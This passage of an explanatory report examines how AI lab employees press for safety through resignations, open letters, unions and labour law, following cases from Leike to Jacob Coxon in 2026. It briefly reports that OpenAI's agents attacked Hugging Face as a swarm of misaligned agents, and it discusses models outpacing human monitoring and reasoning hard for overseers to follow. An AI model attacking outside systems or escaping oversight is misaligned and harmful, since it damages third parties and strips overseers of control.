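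If Amodei is right, his recruits have overcome one of Hirschman's objections to exit, that managers do not learn from it what was wrong. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he did not name the practices that spread this way. The founders' departure also did harm if, as Shaya Zarkesh claims, Anthropic made the race faster. It did give later dissenters at OpenAI somewhere else to work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

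In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that time.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the company had 100 units when it made the promise and its total doubled every year, the team might still get only 20 units each year, or 20 units spread over the four years.

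| Year | OpenAI's total | Team's share with 20 units a year | Team's share with 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept even the promise it made. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips, and the team never got close to the promised 20%. They spoke anonymously, but Leike had just said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI could have replied that it had three years left to deliver, but it had already dissolved the team.

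### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such criticism and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only safe superintelligence.

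Sam Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then moved the remaining members of the Superalignment team into other research groups, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, left in October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. But he said he was leaving mainly to publish freely and be less biased, so his departure was only partly a protest. OpenAI also disbanded his team.

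OpenAI made two changes that its critics could welcome. It withdrew its exit agreements after Kokotajlo refused to sign them and a journalist exposed them. Its board also set up a safety and security committee eleven days after Leike's post. Altman sat on the committee at first but left in September, when OpenAI said the committee would have the power to delay a release.

The committee is harder to attribute to the resignations. Most of the directors had joined during or after the crisis of November 2023, and they may have wanted closer supervision of safety anyway. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model, so the resignations did not hold up that work.

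William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 alongside Helen Toner, the former director. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Senator Richard Blumenthal thanking the witnesses and describing a draft framework for regulating AI that he had written with Senator Josh Hawley. Blumenthal feared that Congress would do too little, too late, as it had with social media. Two years later, KSL reported that Congress was still unwilling to rein in AI.

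### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. He also said he might study poetry.

Sharma did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise or ask it to do anything, so it is hard to say what a successful response would have been. About two weeks later, the company dropped its pledge to pause. Staff had been discussing such a change for a year, and his letter did not mention it, so the timing alone does not show that the company was replying to Sharma or that he was protesting the change.

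### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon specialised in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code, rather than in safety. He joined OpenAI in 2023, and a colleague there remembered him as a "normal researcher", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A friend tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it might be dangerous for the world. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left, but he assumed that governments would agree to slow AI down if they needed to.

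Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he took his concerns to his managers and considered a job in safety research, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He decided that even safety research would make him "complicit in the race". He consulted Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to leave.

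On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff admitted this fear in private but sounded calmer in the press. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he urged other lab employees to "call for different conditions". He suggested that slowing the race might take agreements between labs or a temporary ban on making models more capable.

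Coxon's accusations were about the race between labs rather than particular misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected a company under that much pressure to cut corners eventually. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not claim either lab's safety work was fake. He rejected the label "whistleblower" because he had not revealed any secrets.

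He had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he no longer stood to profit if its value rose. That made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating the power of its models to promote the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so his criticism could have cost him money.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Within an hour and a half of Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have such a plan. He later added that present models posed little risk of this kind.

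Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the most senior employees were generally the most worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Marks thought companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is unusually direct evidence on whether safety-motivated employees check commercial pressure. Marks was free to criticise his company in public and his seniors mostly shared his fears, yet he thought commercial pressure outweighed those fears.

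Anthropic told reporters that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that its own safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned.

In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reported that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, while Leike's resignation had a reach of 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Paddo attributed the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thought the public was already more anxious after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's claim to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

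Both explanations are plausible, and there was also some preparation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Researchers at AI safety nonprofits then spread his message. Some of his opponents called the episode a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest labs. He replied that he had decided to leave on his own and asked for advice afterwards. A planned launch might explain some of the views, but not why managers at Anthropic agreed with him.

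### Did he change the chief executives' minds?

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, and Altman agreed the same day. Much had already happened before the researcher posted anything, so his resignation alone may not explain their statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
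| Late July | More than 1,300 lab employees sign a letter asking for ways to slow AI development |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their work |
| Early September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that AI is advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay and Altman supports it |
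| 13 September | Amodei tells CNN that he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree" |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Both developments came before Coxon's resignation. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei's 3,800-word piece never mentions Coxon. Altman said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

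Chief executives have an obvious reason to deny that a junior employee pushed them into anything, so their accounts do not settle the question. One way to think about it is to ask how likely Amodei was to make such a proposal that month anyway. Call that chance p₀, and call the chance after the resignation p₁. If the resignation could only have made the proposal more likely, the probability that it made the difference is

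(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If Amodei had a 60% chance of publishing the essay without Coxon's resignation and a 90% chance with it, the probability that the resignation made the difference is one third. If the chance without it was only 10%, that probability rises to 89%. The events of July and August suggest a higher chance without the resignation than the four-day gap alone would. Dated drafts of the essay and records of when Anthropic first approached outside evaluators would help settle the question.

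Coxon may well have affected when Amodei published the essay and how many people read it without affecting what it proposed. The two differed most over what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The only measure Anthropic adopted on its own was to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae, Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company computers, and the right to publish findings without its editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unflattering. Everything else in the plan depended on other companies or on governments. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement with Coxon had "changed nothing". That is too harsh if the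 evaluators do get this access, since they may learn things Anthropic would rather keep quiet, although they cannot order the company to stop.

In November Amodei wrote that the evaluators had begun work. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic completed its stock-market listing that month, ten weeks after Coxon resigned.

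### Senators and a city council

Politicians responded quickly too. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" on television, and independent Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause. Both had already been working on AI legislation, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Representative Ted Lieu described Coxon's post as "exhibit number 739" in the case for a bill he already supported. President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

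Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. He said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems, outside checks before some systems could operate in the city, and a right for people harmed by AI to sue. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported his view that a kill switch might help in the short term but would not be enough without a slowdown in frontier development.

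Menin also got the labs to answer questions in public, after warning that she could compel them to attend. Asked how likely a catastrophe was, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as 20%. She added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. OpenAI's staff can quote this standard to their own leaders. Neither Marks nor Hubinger thought the industry could meet a standard this strict for superintelligence.

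### Who is left behind

When safety-motivated employees resign, the people who remain are on average less worried about safety. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 employees put safety first. Fifteen of the 30 leave, and the lab replaces them from a pool of candidates in which 10% put safety first. On average, 1.5 of the 15 recruits will put safety first. Together with the 15 who stayed, that makes 16.5 out of 100 employees, down from 30.

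If half of the remaining safety-first employees leave in each later round and the lab replaces them from the same pool, their share falls to 9.1% and then to 5%. Even if everyone left at the same rate, their share would still drift down to the 10% found among candidates. Over several years, whom a lab hires can therefore matter as much as who resigns in protest.

Kokotajlo described losses on a similar scale at OpenAI. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described people giving up individually. His figures cover people in safety jobs rather than people who put safety first, so they would have left out Coxon.

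As a group of committed employees shrinks, its influence may fall faster than its size. If nervous colleagues will sign a letter only after they see 20 names, a group that shrinks from 30 to 16 can no longer get them to sign.

The invented example leaves out people who change their minds. To bring the share back to 30%, 13.5 of the other 83.5 employees would have to do so because of the 15 resignations, or about one in six. Coxon moved in this direction. He saw OpenAI's safety staff leave in 2024, stayed two more years, and then resigned.

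The example also depends on recruits being less worried about safety than the people they replace, which was not always true. OpenAI hired Leike soon after Anthropic's founders left, and he resigned over safety three years later.

People who leave one lab don't necessarily leave the industry. If all 15 joined a second lab that also had 100 employees, 30 of them safety-first, then 45 of its 115 employees, or 39%, would be safety-first. The two labs together would have roughly as many safety-first employees as before, but the first would have far fewer people to object to a dangerous decision. Leike's move to Anthropic had this effect on a small scale, and Coxon avoided it by leaving the industry.

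### Whether to quit or stay

*Ten people on the inside* (2025), the essay about ten worried employees at a reckless company, makes a well-known case for staying. Its author, Buck Shlegeris, runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. By his reasoning, an employee should be most reluctant to leave the companies that worry her most, because few others there would put safeguards in place. One more safety-minded employee matters less at Anthropic, where many people want to use reasonable safeguards.

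Some readers doubted Shlegeris's suggestion that a reckless company would give the ten people 3% of its computing power. One critic thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team and then taken back. In the table above, 20 units a year fell to 2.5% of the total by the fourth year, so the comparison is reasonable. If OpenAI would not give that much to a team led by its own chief scientist, a more careless company would be unlikely to give it to ten people without his standing. Another reader guessed that even ten carefully chosen people would get closer to 1%. He thought that they might still achieve something, but that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably would not.

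#### Replaceability

How much a lab loses when someone leaves depends on who replaces her. Suppose a safety researcher does 10 points' worth of safety work a year inside a lab and could do 6 outside it, and her replacement would do 8. If he would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety, her leaving raises the total from 10 to 14, so she should go. If he was already doing 5 points' worth of safety research at a university, her leaving lowers the total from 15 to 14.

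The case for resigning is stronger for somebody who makes models more capable, because those who fear AI may be glad to see that work slow down. One researcher's departure rarely slows it much. The Wall Street Journal's profile of Coxon, which Hindustan Times republished, described him as one of hundreds like him. A participant in another online debate guessed that if only the worried researchers quit, progress would slow by 1% while the field's awareness of the danger fell by 10%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real objection to mass resignation. The objection is weaker if worried researchers have little influence anyway.

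#### Access to information

Employees see models that the public has not seen, and may be the first to learn that one is dangerous. Once they leave, their knowledge goes out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in early 2024 could not have known from her own work what its agents were capable of in July 2026.

People who advise against working at labs reply that this advantage is smaller than it looks. Labs can restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, so new recruits may never see it. A lab may also keep an employee away from important projects after she raises the alarm even once, so she might wait for unmistakable proof of danger, which might never come.

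Embedded evaluators could offer a third choice. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and publicly backed Coxon's account. Two weeks later Amodei named METR as the kind of group that could have employee-like access to a lab. An embedded evaluator could still see inside a company without depending on it for shares or promotion, but the company could withdraw that access as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

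#### The effect of speaking out

Public departures provide the best argument for quitting. Kokotajlo gave up a job with some influence over OpenAI's research. Within weeks, his refusal to sign the company's exit papers had helped free hundreds of former colleagues from them. He then ran a research group that forecasts how AI might develop, and two years later he was advising Coxon. Some of his supporters believe he did more good by leaving than he could have by staying, and it is hard to think of anything comparable he could have achieved at OpenAI.

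An employee considering resignation cannot count on the same result as Coxon. By the blog's figures, the resignations of Sharma, Leike and Coxon reached about 1 million, 6 million and 169 million people's screens, respectively. The average is 59 million, but two of the three fell far below it, and many others left without any public message. Coxon was surprised by his success, which depended on the Hugging Face attack and on colleagues' willingness to agree with him in public, neither of which he controlled.

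An employee's reason for leaving also affects whether she raises it first and whether leaders can persuade her to stay. One former OpenAI researcher wrote that he left partly because he thought its leaders were untrustworthy. He said its safety policies were not a major reason, and that if they had been, he would have raised specific objections inside the company before leaving. An employee who wants better protection against model theft can tell leaders what would persuade her to stay, and they can decide whether to provide it. Another promise is unlikely to keep an employee who no longer believes what leaders tell her.

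## Open letters, protests and unions

Employees can object without quitting, and they are safer doing it as a group. Since 2018, staff at AI labs and their parent companies have repeatedly tried to act together. They have found it much harder to make their leaders give up anything valuable than to collect signatures.

### Six campaigns

| Campaign | Participants | Demand | Cost to management of agreeing | Outcome |
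|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands of Google employees signed a petition and several resigned | End a Pentagon contract for AI that analyses drone footage | A small contract, and perhaps larger ones later | Google did not renew the contract |
| Google sit-ins, April 2024 | Dozens of employees | Cancel a cloud contract with Israel's government | Google's part of a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
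| Letter for California's bill SB 1047, September 2024 | More than 100 current and former lab employees | The governor should sign a bill on the safety of the largest models | New legal duties and possible lawsuits | The governor vetoed the bill |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Roughly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | Refuse the Pentagon two uses of AI: mass surveillance at home and killing without human oversight | Pentagon contracts, and possible retaliation by the government | Both companies agreed to Pentagon deals |
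| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | More than 600 Google employees | Refuse classified military work | A Pentagon contract | Google signed the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 lab employees | The US government should help develop ways to slow AI | Very little for now | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

Maven is the best-known success. Google also promised that year not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. But Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* notes that the data company Palantir took over the contract, and Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025.

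Some employees disagreed with their own companies by signing the letter supporting SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the decision was his and not the companies', so the veto is weak evidence about how much influence employees have over company leaders.

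Protest seems to have become less effective at large technology companies. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) counts 153 protests, leaks, lawsuits and other political actions by Google and Microsoft workers in US newspaper coverage since the late 1980s. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests such as petitions were the most common, at 22% each. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, though editors may just have lost interest.

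Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer partly because companies learned from the early protests. They retaliate more, and some sign contracts that forbid them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. A clause like this makes it harder for a company to give in, since it would have to break a contract as well as lose the revenue.

### The Pentagon letters

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift restrictions on military use of its models. Dario Amodei refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

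Google and OpenAI employees published the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" to stop the Pentagon from playing the labs off against one another. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. By the evening of Thursday, 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures soon afterwards, about half of them anonymous. The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked that the signatories were Google or OpenAI employees.

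More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

At first the campaign seemed to be working. On the Friday, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But OpenAI then made a deal with the Pentagon, and in late April Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Lovely thought that the guardrails in these deals were, at best, easy to get around.

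The Google deal went ahead despite a new letter to Sundar Pichai from more than 600 employees. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026), which represents some of Google's staff and contractors in the US and Canada, had warned in February that many workers expected Google to give in if it faced the same pressure as Anthropic.

The February letter showed employees at each company that colleagues at the other agreed with them. But the leaders of each company needed to know what the other's leaders would sign, and the letter could not show that. The Pentagon had also made refusal look risky by carrying out its threat against Anthropic. The 600 signatures at Alphabet came from only about 0.3% of its nearly 200,000 employees. Many of the others had nothing to do with AI, but even a much larger share would have had little influence without a threat to stop work.

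Anthropic kept its restrictions and challenged the "supply chain risk" label in court, but its chief executive had chosen that position himself.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for companies and countries to slow automated AI research together.

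The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy in Washington and had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The open letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The number from OpenAI grew from 330 at launch to 394. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people on LinkedIn who listed each company as their employer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduced his figures.

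| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn counts can include people who have left, so the true shares may be higher. They are still far below the 97% of OpenAI's staff who signed the letter supporting Altman in November 2023. But senior people were well represented, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned.

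OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Signing was therefore fairly safe, at least at those two companies. A copy of the launch list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so about 24% hid their names, compared with about half on the February letter. The difference is consistent with employees feeling safer agreeing with their chief executive than opposing him, though the February letter's subject, military work, may simply be more sensitive.

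The careful wording also attracted people who disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who signed was "not in favor of stopping". thezvi thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing important names. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused it of "softpedaling" a danger that many experts think could destroy civilisation. A blunter letter might have had 200 signatures, none from a chief executive, but 200 people who all wanted a slowdown might be easier to organise than 1,300 who wanted different things.

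#### Can it restrain the leaders who endorsed it?

The letter did not directly restrain the labs. It made no demands of them, and it explained why no lab could be expected to slow down alone. A chief executive could quote that explanation to justify releasing a model.

Employee pressure could help leaders who want to slow down but fear their rivals. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both.

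The signatories wanted governments to create ways to check what each lab was doing and hold it to an agreement. This would change what the labs do only if their leaders and the government accepted a limit, which the staff helped make easier to propose. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

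Endorsing the letter may also have committed the leaders a little. An employee can now ask why a company that wants to be able to slow AI is lobbying against one way of doing so. The question would embarrass the company but wouldn't force it to change its position.

A letter to officials can restrain a lab when the officials already have power over it and its leaders have not approved the wording. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a planned restructuring that would have ended the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The following month OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control, and cited its discussions with both attorneys general. They had been examining the plan before the letter, and Elon Musk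 was suing over it, so the letter may have had only a small part in the result. But it went to officials who could block the plan, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked for powers that did not yet exist.

### Do letters win only what is cheap?

The six campaigns fit the hypothesis that staff succeed when their demand requires little sacrifice from leaders or when leaders already agree with it. Giving up Maven was a small sacrifice, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with "Pacing the Frontier". The other four demands required larger sacrifices, and all four failed.

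If two successes fell at random among six campaigns, the chance that they would be these two is one in 15, or about 7%. This overstates the strength of the evidence. The two Pentagon letters were parts of one dispute, and it is easy to decide that a demand required little sacrifice after the company has granted it. Google's leaders had reason to see Maven as a way into much larger military contracts, so they may have thought they were giving up more than the contract itself was worth. "Pacing the Frontier" counts as a success because the labs endorsed it, but creating the government tools it requested is a much bigger task.

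The strength of the employees' threat could also explain the pattern. Several people resigned over Maven, and others might have followed when Google badly needed engineers. The signatories of the 2026 letters did not threaten to leave or stop work. If threats matter most, a letter backed by a strike might win an expensive demand that a petition could not.

Separating the two explanations would require a campaign in which many essential employees credibly threatened to leave unless their lab gave up something valuable that its leaders, investors and partners all wanted to keep. None of the six campaigns meets these conditions. The November 2023 letter made a credible threat, but investors and most executives wanted the same outcome as the staff.

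### The union at Google DeepMind

After the Pentagon letters failed, some employees looked for a form of organisation that would last longer than a petition. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that recognition would cover around 1,000 people and be the first at a frontier lab.

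The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. Only its members could vote, so the result does not show what most of the 1,000 wanted. Google said the request was at an early stage and that staff as a whole had not voted to unionise.

The organisers wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind's founders had obtained similar commitments when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, Google agreed to keep the lab's technology out of military hands and to put any AGI under an ethics board, which met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away. Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

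Staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop making important improvements to Gemini but continue minor updates so that nobody would notice. A research strike would put strong pressure on a lab, since a model that stops improving soon falls behind its rivals. But staff cannot bargain very well with a secret strike, because leaders have to know about it before they will offer anything to end it.

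It would also be risky under British law. A union must hold a ballot and give the employer notice before industrial action, including a partial refusal to work. Employees who join unofficial action lose most of their protection against dismissal.

Union recognition also would not oblige Google to discuss military contracts. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can ask a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to impose recognition, but imposed recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more.

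The demand for a personal right to refuse work is more promising. In 1977 a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, so the union had no legal immunity. But Lord Denning said it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term letting members refuse such work. DeepMind's staff could ask for such a term, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

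### Scott Alexander's case for unions

Interest in organising spread after Coxon resigned in September. According to a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times, employees at several labs urged executives to pause development, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aimed to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

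In November the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that safety-minded employees who stay should organise, with or without an official union. He thought they could demand that a lab admit outside evaluators by a fixed date, disclose how it divides its computing power, or justify dismissals such as those of three OpenAI safety researchers in October. An organised staff could also help leaders who mean what they say, because outsiders have more reason to believe a chief executive's promise if employees will make trouble when he breaks it.

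His argument rests mainly on scarcity. Good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, he wrote, and if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate. It probably would, but it might not concede much. At $40 million each, a dozen researchers are worth $480 million, less than the $600 million that a six-week delay cost in the earlier example. They could win the delay only if losing them together cost the company far more than losing them one by one.

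### What US labour law protects

Alexander is right that two or more employees can have legal protection without forming an official union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union machinists in Baltimore whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop.

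He also proposes calling the group a research council if "union" sounds too hostile. That would be fine if the employees ran it themselves. But the company could break the same act if it set up or funded a council that negotiated over working conditions, because the act forbids employers from dominating labour organisations.

The main legal difficulty is the purpose of the protest. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who handed out leaflets about the minimum wage, because the subject affected them as employees even though their employer did not set it. But the Court said some causes are too remote from the job to be protected. Alexander accepts this limit and says even the destruction of the world would probably not count as a workplace issue, because it would not affect the workplace more than anywhere else. He suggests finding demands that concern both safety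 and employment. The table applies the general rule to some likely demands, with answers predicted from cases about other industries.

| Demand | Would the law protect a strike over it? |
|---|---|
| No layoffs when AI takes over research tasks | Probably |
| No retaliation against staff who report dangers | Probably |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Probably, if the complaint is about workload |
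| Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Doubtful |
| Delaying a model that might endanger the public | Probably not |

The demands that would most restrain commercial pressure have the weakest protection. Employees could tie such a demand to an employment complaint by striking over the automation of their own jobs and asking for slower development as the remedy. But the company could then offer generous severance pay, which would settle the complaint without reducing the danger.

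Employees can also be lawfully dismissed for public criticism. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. Researchers who publicly call their company's model dangerous would be safer if they explained how the danger affects their work. California law may also help them, because it forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activities. This could cover signing a petition to the government, though probably not stopping work.

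#### Supervisors and managers

Alexander says a company could not fire people simply for belonging to an employee organisation, but the National Labor Relations Act does not cover supervisors. It defines supervisors as people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to exercise certain other powers over them. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy.

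Many of the best-known critics may therefore have no protection. In general, the law is less likely to protect people who have more say over a model when they object to it. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks lead safety teams at Anthropic, and if they have enough authority over their colleagues, the company could lawfully dismiss them for helping to organise a strike. Job titles alone don't determine who is protected, and a researcher who only coordinates a project may still count as an employee.

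#### Strikes and dismissals

In a strike over pay or conditions, an employer may hire permanent replacements, but the strikers remain entitled to return when suitable jobs become free. Alexander slightly understates this protection in writing that a company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are taken. The law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work but slow down, as in a research strike.

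Employees can strike over something unrelated to their jobs if they accept the risk of dismissal, and a lab would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers at once. Legal protection against being fired for striking is worth less to these employees than to most workers. A company that unlawfully fires an employee usually has to offer her job back and pay her lost wages, minus what she earned elsewhere. A researcher who found another well-paid job within a month might be owed very little. Her case could also take years, and if AI had taken over much of the lab's research by then, she would return with far less bargaining power.

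### Agreements across companies

A strike at one lab does not stop its rivals from racing, so Alexander's most ambitious proposal is for staff at different labs to act together. Suppose OpenAI's leaders wanted to build a looped transformer, a type of model whose reasoning is harder for people to follow, because they expected Anthropic to build one first. OpenAI's staff could ask colleagues at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If both groups promised to strike if their own company did this, neither company would need to fear that the other would build one first.

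In the earlier example of two labs, strikes would be the penalty for racing. Each lab gains one point by racing while the other slows down, so staff at both would have to threaten losses of more than one point. Each group would also have to believe that the other would strike. Labs without such groups could still go ahead, and Alexander gives Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples. He hopes that an agreement between two labs would become a standard for others or a starting point for governments.

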